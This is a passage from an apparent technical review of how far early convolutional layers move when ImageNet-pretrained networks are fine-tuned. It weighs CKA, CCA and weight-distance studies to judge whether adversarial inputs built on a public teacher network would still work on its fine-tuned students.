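The same example shows how a representation can change even when the spatial filters don't. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the filters [2, 1, 0] and [1, 1, 1] alone but changes the mixing weights from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). The combined filter is now [1.5, 0.5, −0.5]. The teacher gave 0 for both the flat patch (2, 2, 2) and the spiked patch (2, 3, 2), but the student gives 3 and 3.5, so the two patches no longer match.

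### Useful, similar and unchanged are different claims

Statements about general features often run together three claims, which have different consequences for an attacker:

| Claim | Usual test | Consequence for an input built on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Early features are useful for other tasks | Freeze copied layers and measure accuracy | Developers can freeze these layers at little cost, and a perfect match then carries over through them. Nothing follows for full fine-tuning. |
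| Independently trained networks learn similar early features | Compare networks with different random starting weights | The input might even work on networks that never had the teacher's layers, if the similarity extends to built inputs. |
| A network's early features stay the same in fine-tuning | Compare teacher and student | The input should have much the same effect on the student's early layers, if the comparison covers built inputs. |

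The usefulness of a first layer does not imply that training will leave it unchanged. Chowers and Weiss found that frozen random first layers worked almost as well as trained ones, so the random filters were useful enough to count as general by the 2014 definition. Yet when the first layer of a VGG network was free to learn on CIFAR-10, the correlation between its energy profile before and after training was −0.13, close to zero, so it did not stay near its starting point. Gradient descent adjusts a weight whenever doing so reduces the error, even if later layers could have made the same improvement. A pretrained first layer may well move less than a random one, but that would be because it already resembles the result of training.

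Similarity between networks is better evidence for stability, but it is not enough either. If training on photographs leads to one family of filters from almost any starting point, a student that begins with such filters is less likely to leave that family, but its filters can still change within it. For example, suppose a layer has two filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the numbers are the responses to two patterns. A layer with filters (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) has the same energy profile, since the squared responses to each pattern still add up to 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A perfectly matched input would still match after a change from the first pair to the second, because the change is only a rotation. An input designed to excite only the first filter would no longer do so, because the responses would change from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and −0.8.

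Direct comparisons of separately trained networks also allow for general early features to change in fine-tuning. *Convergent Learning* paired each filter in one AlexNet-style network with its most correlated counterpart in another. Pairs matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth, but even in the first layer the correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. Groups of filters in the two networks often covered the same set of patterns but divided it differently among the filters. Guth and Ménard had to rotate one network's representations onto the other's before they could compare mixing weights. The eight master keys also only approximate a network's filters. Replacing each filter in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny with the closest of the eight lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by more than 6 points, because the rest of the network depended on details that the eight patterns omit.

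Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, argue that if a representation works well on many tasks, well-trained networks will discover similar versions of it. They therefore call a layer general if networks learn similar layers on every task. In small networks that computed the electric potential around a charge, this definition and the 2014 transfer test agreed about which layers were general. But the tasks differed only in the position of the charge, and Chowers and Weiss's random filters work well even though they are not what networks learn.

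Stability does not require usefulness or similarity. With a small enough learning rate, even a useless layer stays almost the same.

### What similarity is worth to an attacker

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested whether inputs with matching representations in one network also match in another. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. For ordinary photographs, the last hidden layers of the two networks had a CKA of 0.967. For each of 1,000 photographs, the researchers then adjusted random pixels until the first network represented the result almost exactly like the photograph. They gave both sets of images to the second network, and the CKA between its representations of the two sets was 0.61. With the networks' roles reversed, it was 0.56.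 The two networks agreed on the labels of 52% of the built images in the first case and 35% in the second.

When the search also used the second network's weights to push its representations apart, the score fell below 0.1. This is a worst case, because an attacker without access to the student could not do the same. The two networks also weren't teacher and student. A student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, which should help a match carry over, but how much it helps depends on how far fine-tuning changes the student.

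Choosing which layer to match is also difficult. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, also turned noise into images that matched a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. In many networks, images matched at an early stage closely resembled the photograph, because early layers discard little information. Images matched at late stages often looked like noise to people, and other networks tended to have trouble with the same images that people did. However, a matched input has to produce the same activations as a target that it does not look like. This is hard at early layers, no matter how stable they are. It is easier at later layers, but a match there depends on every copied layer below.

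## How far do early convolutional layers move when the whole network is fine-tuned?

Several groups have measured how far a student's layers move from the teacher's during full fine-tuning. They mostly found that early layers end up closer to the teacher than late ones. The early layers still change, by an amount that depends heavily on the measure and the task.

### ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and clip art

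In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to diagnose five conditions. They trained other students on photographs, clip art and quick sketches from DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. Each student trained on 50,000 images. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-50s on these tasks from random weights.

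The ResNet-50 tested had no batch normalization, which makes its weight distances easier to interpret. Most ResNet-50s do have it, so the results may not hold exactly for them.

ResNet-50 consists of a first convolution and four stages, each with several blocks of convolutions. The table gives the CKA for two of the tasks:

| Networks compared | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
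|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | | | | | |
| Student and teacher | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two sibling students | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Student and network trained from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.08 |
| Two networks trained from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Clip art** | | | | | |
| Student and teacher | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
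| Two sibling students | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Student and network trained from scratch | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Two networks trained from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

On X-rays, the student was most similar to its teacher at the first convolution, where the similarity score was still well below 1, and least similar at the last stage.

Neyshabur and colleagues describe the X-ray siblings as "highly similar" across layers, and say the same of student and teacher. That is fair for the early layers when the comparison is with a pair of networks trained from scratch. It does not fit stage 4, where the student was less similar to its teacher (0.05) than to a network that had never had the teacher's weights (0.08). They also call the 0.08 an order of magnitude smaller than the similarity between siblings, but the siblings scored 0.16, which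 is only twice as high.

In the clip art students, by contrast, the first convolution scored only 0.33, and the deepest layer was the most similar to the teacher's. This is surprising, since clip art of everyday objects has more in common with ImageNet than X-rays do. One possible reason is that the clip art students received about 156,000 updates (100 passes through the data in batches of 32), while the X-ray students received about 39,000 (200 passes in batches of 256).

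The near-zero scores for networks trained from scratch are also odd, since Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of even very different networks. All the scores in this table may therefore be low, and a score of 0.62 here may not mean the same as 0.62 in another study. Comparing pairs of networks at the same layer is safer.

### Siblings can change in the same way

At every depth, the X-ray siblings were more similar to each other than to their teacher. They must have changed partly in the same way, because independent changes should have left them less similar to each other than to the teacher.

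The size of the shared part can be estimated from the table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two long lists of numbers, one for each network. Scale the lists to length 1 and call them t for the teacher and s₁ and s₂ for the siblings. If both siblings have similarity c to the teacher, then

s₁ = c t + √(1 − c²) u₁ and s₂ = c t + √(1 − c²) u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the directions in which the siblings departed from the teacher. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular to t. The similarity between the siblings is then

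s₁ · s₂ = c² + (1 − c²) (u₁ · u₂).

If the two changes were unrelated, u₁ · u₂ would be about 0 and the siblings would score about c². That would be 0.62² ≈ 0.39 at the first convolution and 0.21 in stage 1, but the actual scores were 0.67 and 0.82. Solving for u₁ · u₂ gives 0.46 at the first convolution and 0.78, 0.57, 0.39 and 0.16 in the four stages. The siblings' changes were most alike in stage 1 and had little in common in stage 4.

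The shared change presumably comes from the teacher, task and training settings, which were the same for both siblings. On clip art, the siblings also changed partly in the same way from the first convolution through stage 3. In stage 4, their similarity was 0.12, lower than the 0.25 expected if their changes were unrelated. In stages 1 and 4, they were also less similar to each other than to the teacher, so the X-ray result does not hold in general.

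Someone who can guess a hidden student's task might therefore do better to fine-tune their own student and use it to build inputs, because it would share some of the hidden student's changes. But the siblings in this experiment had the same task, and most students of a public teacher have different tasks.

Even if two siblings change in exactly the same way, a matched input can stop matching in both, because the shared change can move the altered image and its target apart.

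### Distances between weights

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured distances between all the weights of two networks:

| Task | Student to teacher | Sibling to sibling | Two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 |
| Sketches | 195 | 219 | 777 |
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 |

If two siblings moved equally far from the teacher in unrelated directions, the distance between them should be √2 times their distance from the teacher. This would be 336 for X-rays and 222 for clip art. The actual distances were smaller on all four tasks, so the siblings' weights moved partly in the same direction. Weight decay may explain some of this, because it pulls both siblings' weights toward zero.

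The absolute size of these distances is doubtful. An appendix to the paper gives each network's distance from its starting weights. A student starts from the teacher's weights, so its figure should match the one in the first column above. The appendix figures are instead 21 to 38 times as large, at 4,984 for X-rays, 5,668 for clip art, 7,501 for sketches and 5,796 for photographs. A difference in units doesn't explain this, because it would multiply all four by the same factor. The order also differs, with the X-ray student farthest from its teacher in the first column and nearest in the appendix.

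Both sets suggest that on the three DomainNet tasks, fine-tuned networks ended up much closer to their starting weights, or to each other, than networks trained from scratch did. On X-rays, however, the siblings were only slightly closer together than two networks trained from scratch, and according to the appendix, the student moved farther from its starting weights (4,984) than a network trained from scratch did (4,174).

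In the appendix, Neyshabur and colleagues also chart the distances for each module (a layer or block of layers) and report that the distance between networks grows toward the output. These are absolute distances, so the larger size of later modules probably accounts for some of the growth.

### A shared region of low loss

Siblings can have different weights and still be connected in a way that separately trained networks are not. Neyshabur and colleagues took the weights Θ₁ and Θ₂ of two networks and tested mixtures of them,

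Θ = (1 − λ) Θ₁ + λ Θ₂,

for values of λ between 0 and 1. With two siblings, performance did not drop anywhere between the endpoints, and some mixtures did slightly better than either sibling. With two networks trained from scratch, it dropped clearly in between, even when both had started from the same random weights.

They concluded that siblings lie in one "basin", a region of possible weights where the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) is low and fairly even. Siblings with different tasks also seemed to share a basin. All the DomainNet tasks have the same 345 classes, so they could mix a student trained on clip art with one trained on photographs. The mixtures did better than either student alone when tested on one of the two styles.

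Interpolating between the teacher's and student's weights gives a similar result for CLIP, which can classify images without further training. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on satellite images left CLIP with 43.9% of its original accuracy on other tasks. Averaging the student's weights with the teacher's raised this to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on the satellite images.

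For an attacker, a shared basin is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it concerns the whole network's accuracy on ordinary images. Networks in the same basin can have quite different representations: the clip art siblings shared a basin even though their CKA in stage 1 was 0.19. A shared basin also doesn't limit how differently two siblings' early layers respond to an altered image.

Changing an early layer can also strongly affect the layers above it. Neyshabur and colleagues tested trained networks by returning one module at a time to its starting weights. They call a module critical if this causes a large drop in performance. The first convolution was critical on X-rays. Modules became more critical toward the output under their broader definition, which also considers how much random noise a module's weights can tolerate.

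### Early layers stay close even without a teacher

The Neyshabur experiments do not show whether early layers stay closer to the teacher because the teacher's early features are useful. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested this better by comparing each layer before and after training, both in students and in networks that started from random weights. If early layers stay close to their starting point only because the teacher's features are worth keeping, early layers that start from random weights should not stay close to theirs.

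The experiments used about 250,000 photographs of retinas, for diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes, and 223,000 chest X-rays. The networks were ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and several small networks with four or five convolutional layers. One of these, CBR-Small, has 2.1 million weights, compared with 23.6 million in ResNet-50.

They measured similarity with CCA, treating each position in a feature map as a separate data point so that they had more data points than neurons. For one retina photograph, ResNet-50's first convolution produces 64 feature maps of 294 by 294 positions, which gives 86,436 data points for 64 neurons. They sampled from these to keep the calculation manageable.

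In every network, the lowest layers stayed the most similar to their starting point, even when the starting weights were random. This suggests that early layers tend to stay close to where they start, which Goerttler and Obermayer also found later.

The teacher's weights still made some difference in the lowest two layers (or stages, in ResNet-50), where the similarity between the layers before and after training was clearly higher for students than for networks trained from scratch. Further up, there was little difference. Raghu and colleagues concluded that any meaningful reuse of the teacher's features was mostly confined to those lowest layers.

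Raghu and colleagues also compared siblings, using the same measure:

| Networks compared | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sibling ResNet-50s | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Two ResNet-50s trained from scratch | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

A common teacher raised the similarity by 0.22 at the first convolution but by only 0.04 at the last stage. The networks trained from scratch had a CCA similarity of 0.65 at the first convolution, where Neyshabur and colleagues' CKA was below 0.01. CCA and CKA are different measures, but such a large gap is another reason to be cautious about the absolute CKA scores.

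### A small network lost some of its edge filters

Large networks changed less than small ones in these experiments, especially in the lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50 having far more weights than the medical tasks require, which lets it learn those tasks without changing its early layers much.

Part of their evidence is that ResNet-50's first convolution kept traces of its starting weights. They compared the first convolutions between pairs of networks with different starting weights, before and after training. The similarity before training predicted the similarity afterward well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.75 in one comparison and 0.84 in another. This was not true of ResNet-50's higher layers or of CBR-Small.

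Pictures of the filters show the same difference. After training on retinal images, ResNet-50's first-layer filters looked much as they had before. CBR-Small's filters changed much more, and some of the edge filters from its teacher disappeared. When CBR-Small was trained from scratch, it did not seem to develop edge filters. The pictures include only some of the filters, so they do not establish how many CBR-Small lost. They do show that pretrained edge filters don't always survive fine-tuning, as they would if every image task needed them.

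The inherited filters were still useful at the start of training. Copying only the teacher's first convolution into ResNet-50, with all other weights random, sped up training more than adding any later block did. Artificial edge filters computed from a formula worked equally well, so the first layer apparently contributed a good general set of edge filters, and the teacher's exact weights were not essential.

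### Does weight change really increase with depth?

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, report that the closer a layer is to the input, the less its weights change in fine-tuning. They use this to justify an attack that targets a teacher's early layers. Their evidence is one chart each for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The charts plot the Frobenius norm of the difference between the student's and teacher's weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

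Their description does not mention dividing by the number of weights. Rescaling the whole chart does not solve this problem, because it leaves the ratios between large and small layers as they were, or changes them in a way that has nothing to do with layer size. The table below extends the earlier example, in which fine-tuning moves every weight by exactly 0.001, to whole stages of a standard ResNet-50:

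| Part of the network | Convolutional weights | Distance from teacher | Distance divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 9,408 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Stage 1 | 212,992 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Stage 2 | 1,212,416 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Stage 3 | 7,077,888 | 2.66 | 0.69 |
| Stage 4 | 14,942,208 | 3.87 | 1 |

The distance rises steeply with depth even though all the weights moved equally far. The first convolution's weights would have to move 40 times as far as stage 4's for the two distances to match. A rising curve for ResNet-50 therefore doesn't show whether early weights moved less than late ones, equally far, or considerably farther. If the chart compares single convolutions instead of stages, the bias is smaller, but still up to 16-fold.

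ResNet-101 provides a slightly better test. Its third stage has 23 blocks and about 26 million weights, more than the 15 million in its fourth. If all weights moved equally far, the curve for whole stages would peak at stage 3 and then fall by about a quarter. A rise from stage 3 to stage 4 would therefore need an explanation other than the number of weights. It would still be weak evidence about the first convolution, which is as small as in ResNet-50.

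The chart is most convincing for the vision transformer, the only one of the three networks that is not convolutional. A standard vision transformer of this size has 12 blocks with about 7.1 million weights each, so layer size cannot explain a distance that rises from block to block. If the curve compares single blocks, it is evidence that early blocks changed less. For their attack tests, however, Ban and Dong put the first block in its own group and the others in groups of two or three. If the chart uses the same groups, the first group's distance would look smaller.

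Ban and Dong may still be right about convolutional networks, since the CCA results, which do not depend on the number of weights in this way, also show the lowest layers changing least. But their weight chart adds little to that evidence, and the relative distance would have been a better measure. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) uses the relative distance to study networks fine-tuned for satellite images. It also measures whether the main directions of each weight matrix survive, which the size of the change alone does not show.

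### Other tasks and networks

Much of the evidence so far comes from large collections of medical images, which may not be typical. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, compared students with networks that received only the average and spread of the teacher's weights in each layer, and so had none of its features. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50's area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.800 with the teacher's weights, 0.794 with only their statistics and 0.796 with ordinary random weights. The teacher's weights mattered much more on photographs of skin lesions, the collection most similar to ImageNet. Recall, the share of cases identified correctly, was 0.795 with them, 0.635 with only their statistics and 0.664 with random weights.

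The X-ray results from 2019 and 2020 may therefore describe students that benefited unusually little from their teacher's features. Matsoukas and colleagues call this an isolated case. They also found that convolutional networks reuse features fairly evenly throughout their depth, rather than mainly in the lowest layers. But greater reuse does not necessarily mean less change. Starting from the teacher rather than from scratch raised the clip art student's accuracy from 57.9% to 74.3%, yet the student's first convolution had a CKA of only 0.33 with the teacher's.

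Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues tested more kinds of convolutional network, fine-tuning VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet-50 on photographs of scenes, animals and fruit. They compared each student with its teacher as training progressed. Early layers consistently stayed closest to the teacher on both distance measures. The distance tended to grow during training in almost all layers, so the length of fine-tuning matters when comparing studies.

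The fruit students moved farthest from their teachers. For ResNet-50, the average distance was 0.41 for animals, 0.55 for scenes and 0.75 for fruit. For VGG19, it was 0.35, 0.33 and 0.92. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues attribute this to the fruit pictures' plain white backgrounds, which are unlike ImageNet's. However, they used a learning rate of 0.001 for fruit and 0.0001 for the other tasks, and the larger steps could have caused some or all of the difference. One filter in ResNet-50's layer 25 shifted its response from the fruit to the white background, which suggests that the images had some effect. But that layer is about halfway through the network.

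### Few recent measurements

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have measured early convolutional layers. In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) tracked weight distance and CKA while fine-tuning a small convolutional network, but they froze its first two convolutional blocks. Their finding that students moved less when the teacher had trained on similar images therefore applies only to later layers.

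Recent work has mostly turned to transformers. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) tracks CKA as three vision transformers are fine-tuned. In *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), Rangnekar, Miranda and colleagues used CKA to study transformers pretrained on CT scans and then fine-tuned to outline tumors in MRI scans. They found that students reusing more of the teacher's features were not necessarily more accurate.

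*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning only the last block at a high learning rate changed CLIP's weights more in total than fine-tuning all of them at a lower rate. The student with only its last block tuned still kept 83.8% of the teacher's accuracy on other tasks, compared with 22.3% for the fully tuned student. In convolutional networks too, a single distance for the whole network can therefore be larger when the early layers have not moved than when every layer has changed.

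Nobody seems to have published layer-by-layer figures for current convolutional designs such as ConvNeXt that are comparable to those for ResNet-50. Estimates of how far their first layers move have to rely on experiments with older networks, and those experiments disagree about the size of the change.

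## What makes early layers change more or less?

Studies disagree about how much early layers change partly because they measure change differently. The task, the teacher and the training settings also matter, though few experiments vary only one of these at a time.

### The task

Goerttler and Obermayer changed the task and kept the network the same. Their network had four blocks followed by an output layer, and each block had a 64-filter convolution, batch normalization and pooling. They trained five teachers on CIFAR-10's training images, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 of its test images. Some students kept the original labels. Others had every label shifted by the same number of classes, or had partly or fully random labels. Another group trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, with correct or random labels.

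With the original labels, the student's early layers hardly changed from the teacher's, as measured by CKA. Shifted labels and house numbers caused more change, and random labels caused the most. The more random the labels were, the more the representations changed. With fully random CIFAR-10 labels, the student ended up more similar to its teacher's random initialization than to the teacher. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that a network "unlearns" learned structure that isn't useful for the new task. Comparing the student with an unrelated random network would show whether it had moved back toward that initialization or had only lost what pretraining had added.

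The size of the errors may be part of the explanation. A teacher that already labels most images correctly receives small updates, while random labels make most of its answers wrong, so the updates are larger. The results with shifted labels also support this explanation. Shifting the labels only renames the classes, which doesn't alter which features are useful, so it would make no difference on average if the students started with a new random last layer. They therefore presumably kept their old last layer, and correcting its wrong answers also changed the layers below.

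Large errors can't be the whole explanation, though. In networks that started from random weights, random labels instead made the early layers change less than correct labels did. When there were few images, these networks memorized them almost entirely in the last layer.

Real students don't train on random labels, so the results for shifted labels and house numbers are more relevant to an attacker. The house-number students differed from the shifted-label students mainly in a late layer just before the output. The experiment used only one small network, and Raghu and colleagues found that small networks change more than large ones.

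### The teacher's images

Ning and Braza found that later layers change less when the teacher's pretraining images resemble the student's, as one might expect. But Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a teacher changed more when the images were similar. They compared two ResNet-50 teachers, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a similarly large collection of radiology images. They fine-tuned both on seven medical tasks with 480 to about 10,000 images each, using the same low learning rate of 0.00001.

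As measured by CCA, the ImageNet teacher changed less than the RadImageNet teacher, even when fine-tuned on knee scans, which are much closer to RadImageNet's images than to ImageNet's. The two networks were less similar after fine-tuning on the same task than before, and their early layers were about as similar as those of two random networks.

The ImageNet teacher's first-layer filters looked more like Gabor filters, while the RadImageNet teacher's were fuzzier. Neither first layer changed significantly in fine-tuning, so the choice of teacher probably matters more for later layers.

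The difference is hard to attribute to the subject of the images, because the two collections also differ in color, number of classes and variety, and the experiment had only one teacher of each kind. Juodelyte and colleagues recommend higher learning rates and longer training for RadImageNet teachers, which could make those teachers' students change even more.

Across the seven tasks, the gains from pretraining on ImageNet did not correlate with the similarity between teacher and student at any layer, so students that changed less did not benefit more. Pretraining raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.852 to 0.943 for breast ultrasound but only from 0.979 to 0.987 for chest X-rays.

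### Blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images

Early layers may need to change when the new images differ from the old ones in their pixels rather than in what they show. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on 1,000 images with blur, noise, snow or other corruptions. Updating only the first block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for full fine-tuning. When they reversed the order of the labels and left the images unchanged, updating only the last layer worked best, with 93.8% accuracy compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning. Updating only a middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables.

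For a simplified network, they proved that the first layer can undo some corruptions completely. Let W be the first layer's weights, and suppose that every image x reaches the student as Ax, where A is a reversible linear change. If the student's first layer becomes WA⁻¹, then

(WA⁻¹)(Ax) = Wx,

so the later layers receive exactly what they received before and need not change.

A correction like this can break a matched input. Suppose a faulty camera adds half of the middle pixel's brightness to the left pixel, and the student corrects for this by changing the teacher's filter from [1, 0, −1] to [1, −0.5, −1]. The flat patch (2, 2, 2) and the spiked patch (2, 3, 2), which both gave 0 in the teacher, give −1 and −1.5 in the student. But if both patches pass through the faulty camera, they become (3, 2, 2) and (3.5, 3, 2), and the student gives 0 for both. An attacker who can imitate the corruption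 could therefore restore the match.

These accuracy results show which layers are worth updating, not which layers move when all of them are free to. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to that question. They damaged one block of a trained network by adding noise to its weights, then fine-tuned the network. With the first block damaged, updating that block alone gave 92.5% accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave 87.8% and updating only the second block gave 68.8%. They also tried setting each layer's learning rate in proportion to

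‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

the size of its gradient (the direction and steepness in which the error changes with the weights) divided by the size of its weights. This gave the damaged block higher rates than the others. Gradients can thus be concentrated where a repair is needed, at least when the damage is artificial and confined to one block.

The advantage of updating only the first block shrank as the number of corrupted images grew. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on tissue slides from a new hospital, updating only the first layer beat full fine-tuning by 3.3 points with plain gradient descent (SGD), but only 0.5 points with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

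In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) measured relative weight distance in five models that control robots, fine-tuning one part of each model at a time. In all five models, the part that processes images moved farthest when the colors, contrast and noise of the camera images changed, and the language part moved farthest when the wording of the instructions changed. These results don't show how far the first layers would move in full fine-tuning. Each part contains many layers, and a part may move farther when the rest of the model is frozen because it has to compensate for errors elsewhere.

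They also found that updating only the most affected part can be less effective than spreading the same number of trainable weights evenly over the model. When several kinds of change occurred together, one model's success rate was 56.1% with the first method and 62.4% with the second.

How much the images change may matter, as well as how they change. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that a vision transformer's normalization weights change more when the new images differ more from the old ones.

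### Learning rate and number of steps

In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient g from the weights. After T steps,

‖W_T − W_0‖ ≤ η (‖g_1‖ + ‖g_2‖ + … + ‖g_T‖).

A lower learning rate or fewer training steps reduces the maximum distance the weights can move, if the gradients stay about the same size. The actual distance can be much smaller because later steps may undo earlier ones. However, the student networks that Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues studied mostly kept moving away from their teachers.

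Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can erase much of what a network got from its teacher. *Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (2015) reports that, with a large learning rate, a compressed network's starting weights seemed to be "forgotten" and fine-tuning resembled training from scratch. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that pretraining made groups of weights vary widely in size, and that this variation remained after fine-tuning at a low rate but almost disappeared at a high one. This finding is about the size of weights across the whole network, so it doesn't show how much the early filters changed direction.

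Large weights also make a layer change more slowly in networks without batch normalization, as *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) points out. In a simple network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output the same. But the first layer's gradient becomes a tenth as large and its weights ten times as large, so each step changes those weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. Two teachers that compute the same function can therefore have early layers that change at very different rates.

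### Do early layers move most at a single learning rate?

Ro and Choi (2020) argue in *AutoLR* that ordinary fine-tuning changes early layers too much. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to find pictures of the same bird species, using one learning rate for all layers. By their measure, the early blocks changed most in each pass through the data and the late blocks least, which seems to contradict the results from CKA and CCA.

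Their measure divides the weight distance by the number of weights n, not by its square root. If every weight moves by 0.001, the result is 0.001/√n, which is larger for small layers. ResNet-50's first block has 73,728 convolutional weights and its last has 4,456,448, so the first would appear to change almost eight times as much even if all weights moved equally far. Ban and Dong's chart has the opposite bias. The early blocks may really have moved more, but the ranking alone doesn't show that.

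Ro and Choi's experiments with different learning rates are more informative. They found that the sum of a layer's gradients over one pass varied very little, so a tenth of the learning rate produces roughly a tenth of the change. After removing the last two blocks, they cut the rate for the first three blocks to a tenth. The share of searches whose top result was correct went from 67.00% to 67.15%, so slowing the early layers did not reduce accuracy. Adjusting all the rates so that change increased with depth raised the share to 68.33%.

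Developers often use lower learning rates for early layers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes this practice and gradual unfreezing, which trains only the top layers at first and adds lower ones in later passes. Both should keep early layers closer to the teacher's, but according to the review, freezing early layers may limit a student whose images are very different from the teacher's.

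The optimizer can have the opposite effect. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, measured each layer's gradients before the first step of fine-tuning. In vision transformers and ConvNeXt, the gradients were much larger at the start of the network than in the other copied layers, but in two older ResNets they weren't. The difference came mainly from the optimizer used in pretraining. When the researchers pretrained the same ResNet design with SGD, its first layer had smaller gradients than the rest, but with AdamW it had larger ones.

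SGD applies the same rate to every gradient, so a student fine-tuned with SGD from an AdamW-pretrained teacher may change most in its early layers. AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which makes the changes more even across layers. Freezing the beginning of the network raised average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images from about 72% to 76.7% with SGD, but only from 76.0% to 76.5% with AdamW, which supports this explanation.

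Kumar and colleagues measured gradients at the start of fine-tuning rather than how far the layers had moved by the end. Their results are still a reason not to assume that the first layers of a modern convolutional network move as little as those of an older ResNet.

### Penalties that hold weights near the teacher's

Ordinary weight decay pulls a student's weights toward zero, which can also pull them away from the teacher's. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling them toward the teacher's weights instead. Their penalty, L²-SP (for "starting point"), adds

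(α/2) ‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2) ‖v‖²

to the error, where w are the copied weights, w⁰ their values in the teacher and v the weights of the new last layer. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two pulls.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ResNet-101 to recognize dog breeds and compared the output of each neuron or feature map before and after. With L²-SP, the teacher's outputs predicted the student's almost perfectly in the first layers (R² close to 1) and still fairly well in the deepest ones (about 0.6). With ordinary weight decay, important changes appeared even in the first layers. Unlike CKA and CCA, this comparison counts it as a change when neurons exchange roles, so it is a stricter test of whether individual filters have stayed the same.

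The penalty also improved accuracy on all the tasks in their main comparison:

| Student's task | Accuracy with weight decay | Accuracy with L²-SP | Loss on teacher's task with weight decay | Loss on teacher's task with L²-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
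| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

The loss on the teacher's task was measured by putting the teacher's original last layer back on the student. The losses were small with L²-SP, so the student's final representation still worked well with a layer that had never been trained on it.

A simplified calculation in the paper also bears on built inputs. If the error on the new task is a quadratic function of the weights, then along each of its main directions i, L²-SP leads to

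w_i = [λ_i / (λ_i + α)] w*_i + [α / (λ_i + α)] w⁰_i,

where w* is the best solution without a penalty and λ_i measures how strongly the error depends on that direction. With α = 0.01 and λ_i = 0.001, the weights end up 91% of the way from w* to the teacher's values. Ordinary weight decay of the same strength would take them 91% of the way to zero. An attack may depend on responses that the new task hardly uses, and those are the ones that L²-SP would preserve and weight decay would erase. Real fine-tuning usually stops long before weight decay has had its full effect, however.

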